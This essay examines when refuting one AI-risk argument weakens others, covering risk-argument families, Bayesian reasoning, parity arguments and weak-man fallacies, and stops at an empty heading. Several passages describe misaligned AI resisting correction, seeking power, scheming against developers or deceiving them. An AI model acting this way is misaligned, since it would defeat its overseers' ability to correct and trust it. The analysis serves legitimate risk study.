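# When refuting a weak risk argument counts against a whole family of AI risk arguments

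## Arguments, scenarios and conclusions about AI risk

Scientists, philosophers and company leaders have given many different reasons for thinking that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The worst outcomes they discuss, called existential risks, are human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other experts think the danger is close to zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who put it below 1%.

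Much of the debate about AI risk consists of refuting particular arguments. Suppose a listener has heard that an AI system might rewrite its own code over a few days, become far more intelligent than any human and take over the world. Suppose a critic correctly replies that stronger systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, and that companies take years to build the data centres to house them. The listener has also heard other accounts of AI catastrophe, in which terrorists use AI to design a pathogen or a government uses obedient machines to rule forever. Some people would now dismiss those accounts too, and others would believe them as much as before. Either reaction can be right, depending on what exactly the critic has shown and what the other accounts have in common with the one that failed.

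### What a refutation can establish

The critic may have shown only that an argument fails, because a premise is false or because the premises do not support the conclusion. A scenario is one specific way a catastrophe could happen. Showing that a scenario will not happen takes more than refuting an argument for it, and showing that AI poses no risk of catastrophe takes still more. The objection about data centres, if it holds, rules out a takeover within days but not one that takes fifteen years.

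In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) is unusually careful to distinguish a bad argument from a false conclusion. She calls the holes she finds "gaps" and warns that a gap may be fillable, and that she may even expect someone to fill it.

Refuting one scenario is far from refuting the general claim that AI could kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Together with the unintended case, that makes five categories, and every possible event falls into at least one. A critic who wants to show that AI will not kill everyone therefore has to rule out all five. However, exhaustive categories are easy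 to construct, and the existence of a category is no evidence that anything in it is likely. Critch and Tsimerman's examples in each category are invented stories.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid scenarios almost entirely. Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument doesn't specify how, so a critic cannot answer it by refuting one story about a virus or a drone war. The critic needs a reason why humanity survives, and the paper considers four: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the systems have goals that leave humans alone, or humans reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. It fairly adds that these survival stories may turn out to be as speculative as the stories of destruction. But the second premise still needs support, and if critics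 refuted every route to destruction that anyone could describe, confidence in that premise ought to fall too.

The same standard applies to arguments that AI is safe. Refuting the claim that people can always switch off a dangerous system removes one reason for reassurance, but it does not show that a given system is dangerous.

John Pollock, whose theory appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* entry, distinguished undercutting an argument from rebutting it. Undercutting shows that the argument does not support its conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. For example, a woman sees a wall that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Rebutting gives a reason to think the conclusion itself is false. In an example from the textbook chapter *Truth,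 Knowledge, and Reasonable Belief*, a man who saw his friend walk into the library ten minutes ago gets a video call from that friend on a beach five miles away.

### Credence and evidence

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, as a number from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the credence they should have in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

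Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a householder has a credence of 0.2 that there is a mouse in the kitchen, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then finds a torn packet of rice. She thinks the probability of finding one is 0.6 if there is a mouse and 0.1 if there is none, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Her odds rise to 6 to 4 and her credence to 0.6.

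Then she learns that the dog, which opens every packet it can reach, spent the night in the kitchen. The packet would have been torn with or without a mouse, so the likelihood ratio drops to 1. Her credence returns to 0.2 rather than falling to zero, because the dog only undercuts the evidence from the packet. If a camera had run all night and filmed no mouse, her credence would fall below 0.2. For a camera that misses a real mouse one time in ten and never films a mouse that is not there, the likelihood ratio of the empty film is 0.1, which would lower her credence from 0.2 to about 0.02.

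By the same reasoning, a listener who became more worried after hearing the takeover story should return to their earlier credence if a critic then undercuts the story. But the householder may also have counted crumbs on the floor and scratching in the night as separate clues, and the dog explains those too. How much a doubt about one clue should weaken the others depends on how the clues are connected, and probability theory can describe that connection exactly.

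### The main arguments

Grace's post usefully records what people in the field took to be the basic case for AI risk in 2022. The argument is that superhuman AI systems, if built, will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes. Those outcomes will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and the systems will be able to take control of the future, either rapidly or by slowly gathering power and resources. One gap she identifies concerns the word "goal-directed". Buyers have reason to want systems that pursue goals in some sense, but the dangerous sense is a drive to seize anything that might help. She imagines a machine that tidies a house through a huge set of if-then reflexes and never looks for new ways to get houses tidied. If the market favours machines like that, commercial pressure does not support the claim that superhuman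 systems will probably be goal-directed in the dangerous sense.

AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, followed in 2024 with a list of ten arguments. Seven describe a mechanism:

- capable agents with the wrong goals
- AI as a "second species" that comes to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals
- people handing decisions to machines that decide better
- events moving too fast for human choice
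- new power for people whose values others would find catastrophic
- AI speeding up other dangerous technologies
- competition that pushes everyone into behaviour nobody wants

The remaining three arguments do not. They are that developers do not understand the inner workings of their systems, that AI will have very large effects of some kind, and that median members of several expert groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 0.4% to 5%. According to a footnote, the ten arguments often share scenarios and evidence.

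*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, updated September 2026) is a newer and wider survey. It used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast, in episodes from 2018 to March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The pessimistic conclusions rested on 32 different causal mechanisms, thirteen of which appear in only one chain each, including the idea that sexual devices will make men unnecessary. The counts show what guests on one podcast talk about and are little help in judging which arguments are good, but they do show how easily a critic can find a poor one.

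Most of this debate concerns five arguments. The most common of the 32 mechanisms, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that misaligned systems will seek power. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues lay out the steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). People find it hard to specify what they want, as King Midas did. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, so a system with the wrong goal would resist correction. The argument from rapid self-improvement, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, is that a system that can raise its own intelligence gets better at doing so and may soon far surpass humans. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as one step in the argument about misaligned systems, but it can also be a separate claim about speed.

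The misuse argument does not depend on AI turning against people. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to find medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The argument from gradual loss of control does not require malicious intent. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts an open takeover with damage to economic and political structures that builds up slowly until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. In one story by Critch and Tsimerman, robots become the main producers and consumers, farmland is given over to solar panels, and most people starve though nobody set out to kill them. Finally, concentration of power is the worry that a few people will control very capable AI and use it to rule everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as half of a dilemma,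 arguing that misaligned systems are dangerous and that aligned ones would give their controllers more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with.

The table shows which of four premises each argument needs. Rapid takeoff means a jump from roughly human to far superhuman ability in a short time. Failure of alignment means that AI systems do not end up with the goals their developers intended.

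| Argument | Rapid takeoff | Goal-directed systems | Failure of alignment | Hostile users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems that seek power | No, but it makes things worse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rapid self-improvement | Yes | Usually | Usually | No |
| Misuse | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gradual loss of control | No | No | Partly | No |
| Concentration of power | No, but it makes things worse | No | No, alignment must largely succeed | Yes, or at least self-serving ones |

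The entries for self-improvement are marked "usually" because a fast jump in ability could also cause harm by putting the wrong people in charge. Gradual loss of control is marked "partly" because each system may do what its owner asks, yet their combined result may be one nobody chose.

No column has a yes in every row, so a critic who disproves one of these premises leaves some of the arguments intact. The critic with the data centres defeats the argument from rapid self-improvement and rules out one of Grace's two routes to takeover. Showing that alignment is easy would seriously weaken the argument about power-seeking systems but not the one about misuse. It may even strengthen the argument about concentrated power, since a would-be dictator needs obedient machines. But evidence against one risk can also count against another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of misuse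 that corrupts a system's training and so leaves it misaligned, which means that evidence against misuse is also slight evidence against misalignment.

The table omits the premise that AI systems are, or will become, very capable, because nearly all the arguments need it in some form. But they require different levels of capability. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the misalignment argument typically assumes a system at least as versatile as a human, while the argument about AI helping someone with a weapon does not. A permanent halt in AI progress would therefore reduce the first worry more than the second.

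The strength of the evidence also varies between arguments, so the objection that there is no evidence may be reasonable against one argument and plainly wrong against a related one. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, over 100 experts found robust evidence for harms such as AI-generated media and cyberattacks, but had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. They judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was calling behaviour that undermines control a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses incident records up to August, still places misuse among the risks that are already more pronounced in actual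 incidents.

### Four ways of being a family

A family of arguments is a set of arguments that reach similar conclusions and share a premise, form, method or source. How refuting one argument affects the others depends on which of these they share and whether the refutation targets it.

A shared premise is a claim that several arguments need. For example, Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun, who expects AI capability to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, with Yampolskiy, who does not. Settling this would resolve four other disagreements between them, so a single finding about it could legitimately change a listener's mind on several points at once.

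People also bundle claims that do not depend on each other. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. But people can still misuse AI that is only a tool. Eight of the podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' survey argued that the danger comes from human misuse, not from machines acting on their own.

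Arguments share a form when they make the same kind of inference about different things. AI Impacts notes that the argument from capable agents with bad goals seems to apply to corporations too, and asks why corporations are not an existential risk. Philosophers call this a parity argument, since it claims that two cases are alike in the relevant respect, so the reasoning works for both or for neither. If the comparison holds, it counts against every argument that infers domination from superior competence, but not against an argument about pathogens, which makes a different inference.

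A method is a way of arriving at premises, such as extending a trend line. One expert in Field's survey complained that by this reasoning Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would end in transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom. The complaint applies to every forecast that extends a trend without accounting for where it stops, including optimistic ones. For example, LeCun's confidence that countermeasures will appear rests partly on the claim that they always have in the past.

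Refuting a weak argument can also count against other arguments from the same person, organisation or circle. If a forecaster turns out to have been careless, a listener has reason to trust that forecaster's other numbers less. The argument from expert opinion on the AI Impacts list would suffer most, because it depends entirely on trust in the people who give the estimates. The experiment with the medicine-finding system would suffer less, because chemists can check the molecules themselves without trusting the people who raise the concern.

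## Parity arguments in philosophy

The parity arguments that philosophers have studied most closely are about ethics. They are called "companions in guilt" arguments, after a phrase in J. L. Mackie's 1977 book *Ethics*, and philosophers mostly use them to defend morality against the claim that it rests on a mistake. Cowie and Rowland give a simple example in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on these arguments. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so widely about morality. But people also disagree about the age of the earth. The best estimates put it at about 4.5 billion years, some people insist on roughly 6,000, and neither side looks likely to give in. Nobody concludes that the earth has no age, so disagreement alone can't show that there are no moral facts either.

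This reply gives no reason to think that there are moral facts. In Pollock's terms, it undercuts the case against them but does not rebut the conclusion. Cowie and Rowland point out that in more complicated cases, a companions argument does not even show which premise of the target argument is false, only that one of them must be.

### Reasons to act and reasons to believe

Most recent companions arguments are replies to the moral error theory. Error theorists hold that moral judgments try to state facts and that there are no such facts, so every moral judgment is mistaken. Cowie (2016), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, compares their view of morality to the ordinary view of astrology. Suppose a woman sees a stranger being cruel for fun and judges that he ought to stop. She assumes he has a reason to stop even if he enjoys it and local custom permits it. Philosophers call a reason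 categorical if it does not depend on anyone's desires or on social convention. Error theorists think categorical reasons are too strange to exist. Richard Garner found it "hard to make sense of a demand without a demander". If moral judgments require categorical reasons and there are none, then the stranger is doing nothing wrong.

The proposed companions are facts about what people ought to believe given their evidence. Wittwer, in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, gives the example of someone who has the statistics on human lifespans. She ought to believe that she will die before her 120th birthday, however much she wants to live longer. Like a moral "ought", this one does not depend on her desires. If such categorical reasons are too strange to exist, nobody has a categorical reason to believe anything, including the error theory.

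Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If the arguments for the moral error theory succeed, then matching arguments show that there are no facts about what anyone ought to believe.
2. There are facts about what people ought to believe.
3. So the arguments for the moral error theory do not succeed.

Step 1 is the parity premise, and step 2 can be called the existence premise. Some versions of the argument, including one that Cowie quotes, end with the stronger conclusion that the error theory is false. In these versions, the error theory is the claim that there are no categorical reasons of any kind. An error theorist can avoid this conclusion by claiming only that there are no categorical moral reasons.

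### Entailment and analogy

Lillehammer's *Companions in guilt* distinguishes companions arguments by entailment from those by analogy. In an argument by entailment, claims that almost everyone accepts imply the disputed ones. Hilary Putnam, for instance, argued that rational thought about the world already involves commitments about what is good, so anyone who trusts science has already accepted some values. In an argument by analogy, the two sets of claims merely share the feature that made one set look suspicious. The three steps above are an argument by analogy.

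Analogy is weaker because everything resembles everything else in some way. Lillehammer imagines a man who believes in "girds", silvery birds with gills that weigh about 500 grams. A friend doubts that girds exist because of the gills. The man could reply that many vegetables weigh 500 grams or that many fish are silvery, but neither reply addresses the doubt. His best reply is that fish have gills, but this also fails because gills are only odd in an animal that lives in the air. A good analogy has to involve the feature that caused the doubt, and that feature has to be just as troubling in the companion.

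If an entailment succeeds, anyone who accepts the companion claims must also accept at least some of the disputed claims, whereas an analogy only removes one objection to them. But entailments are hard to establish. They may also cover too little, as the encyclopedia entry *Companions in Guilt Strategy* notes, since a sceptic can grant that some things are objectively good and still doubt that anyone has rights or obligations. Both kinds of argument can also backfire, because someone who is very sure that the disputed claims are false may start to doubt the companion claims instead.

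Several analogies together can make a stronger case than one, though. Lillehammer discusses the philosopher Renford Bambrough, who in 1979 drew a series of parallels between ethics and other subjects, especially logic. One is that justification runs out in both, since nobody can defend the basic rules of logic without relying on them. Each parallel removes one ground for singling out ethics for doubt, and sceptics have proposed only a limited number of grounds. Logic might still be more secure than ethics for some further reason, such as that nobody can think rationally without it.

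### Do the two premises conflict?

Cowie objects that the usual reasons for accepting the existence premise undermine the parity premise. People often defend the existence premise by arguing that denying it is self-defeating, because someone who thinks there are no reasons for belief cannot have a reason to believe that. Cowie doubts this defence but grants it for the sake of argument. Denying moral facts is not self-defeating in the same way, because there could be excellent evidence for the error theory even if nothing is right or wrong. The defence therefore supports accepting facts about reasons for belief but not moral facts, so the two are not on a par.

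A defender could instead choose a reason that also applies to ethics. It seems equally obvious that some beliefs are more reasonable than others and that torturing babies for fun is wrong. But anyone who can appeal to the wrongness of torture already has a direct argument against the error theory and doesn't need the comparison with belief. Cowie concludes that every companions argument of this kind is either unsound or redundant.

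He supports this with a case from the philosophy of mathematics. Some philosophers are suspicious of numbers because numbers are abstract and cannot cause anything. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam replied that science cannot do without numbers, and that this is reason enough to believe in them. They did not conclude that belief in abstract objects is justified in general, and their argument gives no support to parts of mathematics that science never uses.

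According to Wittwer, Ramon Das and others quickly replied that this misdescribes parity, which requires the two sets of facts to share the feature that makes them suspicious but not the reason for believing in them. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (Zhou and Borchert, 2023) makes a similar point with a story about ghosts. Alice believes in neither ghosts nor ghouls because both are spooky and she thinks nothing spooky exists. When scientists discover that ghosts are real, she accepts ghosts but still rejects ghouls on the same grounds. She can no longer appeal to that principle, because it allowed no exceptions and she has accepted one, even though her reason for accepting ghosts has nothing to do with ghouls.

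This reply works against an error theorist who says that nothing categorical can exist. It gives Alice no reason to believe in ghouls, and she may find some other reason to reject them. Cowie is right that the comparison alone does not establish moral facts, but the three-step argument was not meant to.

Zhou and Borchert also discuss a more cautious Alice, who thinks only that magical beings are unlikely. If she saw a ghoul eating a corpse in a graveyard, she would believe in ghouls but could still sensibly doubt werewolves. They argue that error theorists cannot use this defence, because it makes no sense to call a metaphysical property rare. But claims about AI are usually cautious in this way. Grace's version of the basic case, for instance, is about what superhuman systems will probably be like. One harmless system with bad goals would refute the claim that all such systems cause disaster,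 but it would be much weaker evidence against the claim that most of them would.

How far an exception should spread also depends on how similar the other cases are to it. Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, describes a parent who returns from a remote island and finds that their very young daughter can answer detailed questions about it, although she had no way to learn the answers. The parent should stop expecting her to get the next question about the island wrong, but should still distrust fortune-tellers. Cosker-Rowland argues that moral reasons and reasons for belief are like two questions about the same island, because both are instances of one basic relation. For example, the fact that a woman is drowning and only you can reach her can be a reason to believe that she will die without your help and also a reason to help her. If the argument is right,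 someone who accepts reasons for belief has little ground for rejecting moral reasons just because they are strange.

Cowie (2016) raises a different objection. When a departure board lists a train for 8:25, an error theorist can agree that this makes an 8:25 departure more probable but deny that there is any further fact about what a passenger ought to believe. If reasons for belief are more than this kind of evidence, the error theorist can reject them and keep the evidence. If they are only evidence, they are not mysterious and make poor companions for moral reasons. Das (2017), in *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, replies that there is no good reason to think any argument can show that the companions strategy is internally inconsistent. He thinks the real disagreement is about whether reasons for belief are categorical in the strong sense, and that what error theorists say about moral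 reasons supports the view that they are.

Philosophers still dispute the parity argument. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (Khuramy and Schulz, 2025) answers recent objections to one way of rejecting it. Khuramy and Schulz conclude that these objections will do little to persuade people who already disbelieve in categorical reasons. That would be a serious weakness, since the parity argument is meant for those people.

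An opponent can even accept the parity premise and reject both claims instead of keeping both. Zhou and Borchert cite Bart Streumer, who defends an error theory about both morality and belief, partly by arguing that nobody can believe it. Few people will accept his view, but the parity premise only establishes that the two claims should be kept or dropped together. A person has to judge separately which to do.

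### A second argument for the same conclusion

Even if the companions argument defeats the objection that categorical reasons are too strange, Wittwer holds that another argument for error theory survives. In this argument, early humans who felt obliged to look after their relatives left more descendants, so natural selection can explain the feeling whether or not anyone really has such an obligation. Beliefs about the location of food, by contrast, helped mainly when they were true. If moral facts don't help explain moral beliefs, Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not believe in things that explain nothing, counts against them.

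Wittwer concludes that the parity premise is false for the evolutionary argument against moral facts, even if it is true for the argument about categorical reasons. Evolution might also explain why people trust past experience as a guide to the future, without mentioning any facts about what they ought to believe. But concluding from this that there are no such facts would require Ockham's razor, which is itself a principle about what people ought to believe. Anyone who argued this way would be relying on the kind of fact they were denying. The moral argument does not have this problem.

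Zhou and Borchert are not convinced. They think a closely related argument by Jack Woods, whose work Wittwer builds on, repeats Cowie's mistake with "self-effacing" in place of "self-defeating". The two sides have to settle this disagreement by examining the evolutionary argument. The failure of the argument about strangeness would not settle it, because the two arguments share little besides their conclusion.

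### Refutation by parallel argument

Companions arguments are one use of a more general method, which *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe, 2008) examines in detail. A critic refutes an argument by comparing it to a similar argument whose flaw is easy to see. Trudy Govier calls this refutation by logical analogy. Suppose someone argues that every advanced AI system is a computer program and most computer programs are harmless, so most advanced AI systems are harmless. A critic could answer that every whale is a mammal and most mammals live on land, so most whales live on land. The whale argument has true premises and a false conclusion, so its reasoning is invalid. The AI argument uses the same reasoning, so its conclusion doesn't follow either, though most advanced AI systems may still be harmless.

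Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, treat an analogy like this as an argument about arguments. They claim that if two arguments have the same deep structure, and this structure is what connects their premises to their conclusions, then the arguments are either both good or both bad. Identifying the deep structure is difficult because two arguments can use nearly the same words but support their conclusions in different ways.

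Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, accepts the general approach but finds that it runs into trouble when people have to weigh reasons against each other. For example, two friends have each promised to be at a lunch, and each concludes that she should go. On the way, one of them comes across a car crash and stops to help. Her promise was a reason to go, just as her friend's was, but helping at the crash outweighed it. It would be silly to tell the other friend that promises are no reason to go. Many arguments about AI also involve weighing reasons, such as whether a risk is large enough to justify delaying a useful technology.

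People often make the same kind of objection by saying that an argument proves too much, meaning that if it worked, it would also establish something plainly false. Critics object in this way to the counting argument, which concludes that trained AI systems will probably scheme against their developers. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, a survey of the debate about morality, suggests judging such an objection by asking whether the argument really extends to the other case and how much we would lose by accepting the extra conclusion. Giving up all knowledge would be an enormous loss. Giving up the idea that people have reasons to look after their own wellbeing sounds bad too, but according to the survey, many moral error theorists would probably do so without much regret.

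### Finding the step that fails

Refuting one argument also refutes another only if they share the step that fails. The arguments about whales and computer programs do share it. The premises about whales are true, so the fault must be in the inference, which is the same in both arguments. But if a critic's parallel argument has a false premise of its own, its conclusion might be false for a reason that has nothing to do with the original.

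If an argument's form is defective, its conclusion does not follow even if all its premises are true. Every argument with the same form fails for the same reason, whatever its subject and whichever side uses it. For example, if it is a mistake to conclude that AI is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe, it is also a mistake to conclude that AI is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous. Arguments that reach either conclusion in a different way are unaffected.

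Refuting a shared premise defeats the arguments that depend on it, but some arguments may need only a weaker version of the premise. For example, the objection about data centres does not affect an argument that only requires AI to become far more intelligent than humans eventually, even if its supporters use the word "superintelligence" whether AI gets there quickly or slowly.

A private premise is one that only a single argument needs. Suppose a writer describes terrorists who use AI to design a virus and then order its DNA from a particular company, and a critic finds out that this company screens every order. That story fails, but other routes to a biological attack may not depend on the company, and a story about a dictator with an obedient robot army doesn't depend on it at all. Dismissing the dictator story simply because it is also about AI and disaster would be an association fallacy.

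It can be hard to tell whether a premise belongs to one argument or is shared by many. For example, a researcher might report that a chatbot tried to deceive its developers, and a critic might show that the researcher misread the transcript. The researcher may simply have been careless, or may have used a standard but unreliable method for inferring a system's intentions from what it writes. If the method is unreliable, every study that used it is in doubt. A critic who wants to discredit more than one study therefore has to show that the method is at fault.

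### The objection from corporations

Comparing the two versions of the argument makes it easier to judge AI Impacts' question about why corporations are not an existential risk.

| Step | AI systems | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Advanced AI systems will pursue goals | Corporations pursue profit |
| Conflict | Their goals will differ from what is good for people | Profit often differs from what is good for people |
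| Ability | They will be more capable than any human | A large corporation can do things that no single person can |
| Conclusion | They will take control, with catastrophic results | They will take control, with catastrophic results |

Corporations have existed for centuries and have not ended humanity. The critic infers that something is wrong with the reasoning in both columns.

One reply to the comparison with corporations is to find a difference that affects the inference. It isn't enough that AI runs on computer chips and corporations have offices. A better candidate is that corporations are made of people. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or quit, and they need food and clean air as much as anyone, so a corporation whose plans would kill everyone would have trouble finding staff to carry them out. Another candidate is the size of the gap in ability. A corporation can outdo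 one person but not the rest of humanity, which includes its competitors, customers and the governments that regulate it. The AI argument is usually about systems that could outdo all of them together.

I find this reply fairly convincing, but it comes at a price.

The defender can no longer rely on the short argument that capable agents with bad goals take over. She needs evidence that AI systems will be far more capable than humanity as a whole, or that they will be able to act without human cooperation. Even if the objection fails against the full argument, it refutes the short version that many people hear first. The difference between corporations and AI systems could also shrink, because a corporation that replaced most of its employees with AI would have fewer people who could refuse to cooperate.

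Millions of corporations should count more than one against a claim about what capable agents usually do, but less than their number might suggest, because they are all exceptions of the same kind. They are strong evidence about the next corporation but weaker evidence about an agent with no human parts.

The other reply is to accept the parallel and say that corporations are dangerous too. It is easy to accept that corporations do serious harm when nobody restrains them, but much harder to accept that they will probably wipe out humanity. Someone who gives this reply therefore ends up defending the weaker claim that capable AI systems with bad goals need restraint. They also have to take seriously the fact that laws, competition and public pressure have so far prevented the worst harm corporations could do.

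If neither reply worked, the "second species" argument would fail too. But the objection would do little to weaken the worry about concentrated power, since a corporation with very capable and obedient AI is one of the things people with that worry fear.

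## Guilt by association and attacks on the weakest opponent

People commit an association fallacy when they reject a claim because it has something in common with a discredited one, although the common feature is irrelevant to its truth. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Claim A is false.
2. Claims A and B share a feature.
3. So claim B is false.

It is invalid to infer that a claim is false because another claim about the same subject is false. For example, the claim that the moon is a ball of cheese is false, but the moon does cause the tides.

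A common variant targets people, concluding that some AI researchers are a doomsday cult because they predict the end of the world, as doomsday cults do. This doesn't follow, because a group can make such a prediction without being a cult. Astronomers, for example, predict that the sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable. Logicians call this mistake an undistributed middle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives it as an example of a formal fallacy, an argument with a recognisably invalid form.

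An extra premise can sometimes repair the argument. Suppose a man has received four letters from strangers who promise him an inheritance if he first pays a fee. All four were frauds, so he throws the fifth away. He is also reasoning from a shared feature, but the fraud works by asking for money in advance, and most letters that do this are fraudulent. Someone who dismisses a claim about AI because it resembles a discredited one also needs the premise that claims with the shared feature are usually false. That premise is easy to defend if both claims rely on the same faulty data, but much harder if they share only a subject.

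### Bad arguments for true conclusions

People commit the argument from fallacy when they conclude that a claim is false because someone gave a bad argument for it. A girl says that 7 is prime because it is odd and all odd numbers are prime. Her brother points out that 9 is odd and not prime. He has refuted her argument, but 7 is still prime. To conclude that 7 is not prime, he would have to reason that if her argument is sound, then 7 is prime; her argument is not sound; therefore 7 is not prime. This is denying the antecedent, another formal fallacy. In Pollock's terms, he would be treating an undercut as a rebuttal.

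Still, a bad argument can be some evidence against its conclusion. If a defence lawyer has had months to prepare and offers only an alibi that fails under scrutiny, the jury may suspect that she had nothing better. Schaden (2017), in *Rational Interaction and the Pragmatics of the Slippery Slope*, assumes that people arguing a case give the strongest argument they have, and that listeners consider what a speaker could have said as well as what they said.

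The jury's suspicion makes sense because the defence chose the argument. If the prosecutor had picked the worst of ten arguments from the defence's files, its weakness would mainly reflect that selection. Similarly, when readers meet an argument for AI risk in an article attacking the idea, a critic has usually chosen it.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished misrepresenting an opponent from choosing a weak one, and Aikin and John Casey later added a third case, arguing against an opponent who doesn't exist.

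A straw man is a distorted version of what someone said. In the encyclopedia's example, one person holds that industrialisation causes global warming, and an opponent refutes the claim that industrialisation causes all of humanity's problems. The first person never made that broader claim. Even if she had, she could still be right about global warming after it was refuted.

A weak man is a bad argument that some people do make, presented as if it represented their whole side. A columnist could accurately quote the podcast guest who worried about sexual devices, then tell readers that people who worry about AI believe this sort of thing. Checking the quotation would not reveal the problem.

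A hollow man is an invented argument from an invented opponent. For example, a speaker says "Some people want to ban all computers" and explains why that would be foolish, without naming anyone who wants it. A listener can respond by asking who these people are. But people have said almost everything on the internet, so with a little searching the speaker can usually find a real person who said it, which turns the hollow man into a weak man.

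### How a weak man hurts other people

In his 2014 Slate Star Codex blog post *Weak Men Are Superweapons*, Scott Alexander argues that people's idea of a category depends on the examples they encounter most. A sparrow seems like a typical bird, but it would look very strange to someone who had grown up among ostriches and emus. In the same way, talking constantly about the Westboro Baptist Church, an American group notorious for picketing funerals, can change people's idea of a typical religious person. Other believers then have to start every argument by explaining that they don't picket funerals. Alexander also thinks that after people see a terrible argument for an idea defeated, they are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when someone offers a much better argument. He calls this the inoculation effect.

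The individual statements can all be true. Alexander imagines a Jewish man in tsarist Russia who hears about a Jewish murderer one day and about greedy Jewish bankers on another. Each time, objecting would seem pedantic, since nobody has said anything about him. Then he disputes a loan with a neighbour, who tells him to give up because everyone will side with the Christian.

People who expect this treatment have a reason to defend allies they think are wrong. A biologist who worries only about engineered pathogens might expect the people who mock a silly story about robot armies to mock her next. She might therefore avoid criticising the story, which helps it persist.

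Alexander also sees an opposite problem. Suppose members of Westboro throw bricks through an atheist's window, and when he complains, as he has every right to, other believers tell him to stop making religion look bad. Alexander's essay relies on invented and anecdotal examples, so it makes the damage plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

### When criticising a weak argument is fair

*Behind every weak argument there's a strong one*, a post on the argumentation blog The Non Sequitur, argues that the fault in a weak man is generalising from a subgroup to the whole group. A critic who names a subgroup, criticises its members' beliefs and draws no conclusion about anyone else has not used a weak man. Such criticism can even help people with better arguments by clearing away the bad ones. The post also responds to the complaint that readers will blame the whole group anyway. It suggests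 that this may be the point, because it gives people a reason to leave bad company. That may be good advice about whom to associate with, but it doesn't show that those people's conclusions are false.

Forum users have since argued about which arguments count as representative. Some cite the writer Julian Sanchez, who observed that the weaker argument is sometimes the one most people actually hold. Few Christians believe because they read Augustine, for example, though he may have defended Christianity better than most. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested a scale based on whether none, some, many or most of a view's adherents hold the foolish position.

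A bolder claim in the forum debate is that readers should be suspicious when a few careful people keep offering better arguments for something a crowd already believes for bad reasons, because it would be a coincidence if the crowd turned out to be right. But this depends on where the crowd got the belief. Some people who accept evolution think that individual animals evolve during their own lifetimes. They are right that species evolve, and this is no coincidence, because they got the conclusion from biologists and garbled the reasons. The suspicion is more reasonable when the crowd held the belief before the careful people argued for it. Good made his argument about self-improving machines decades before social media existed, so a poor version of it on social media today may be a bad copy.

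A critic who attacks a weak argument should say who holds it, how much the opposing case depends on it, and whether the criticism is meant to apply to people who never used it. An argument's popularity may not match its importance. If only two specialists have defended a calculation but everyone else relies on their result, refuting the calculation matters a great deal.

Suppose a campaigner explains why operators might be unable to switch off a dangerous AI system, and concludes that nobody has a good reason to doubt AI risk. Many people do say that we could just unplug it, so he is answering a real argument. But Grace's doubt about whether superhuman systems will be goal-directed in the dangerous sense doesn't depend on whether off switches work. The campaigner's explanation supports only the narrower claim that an off switch doesn't guarantee safety.

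### When the source of a claim matters

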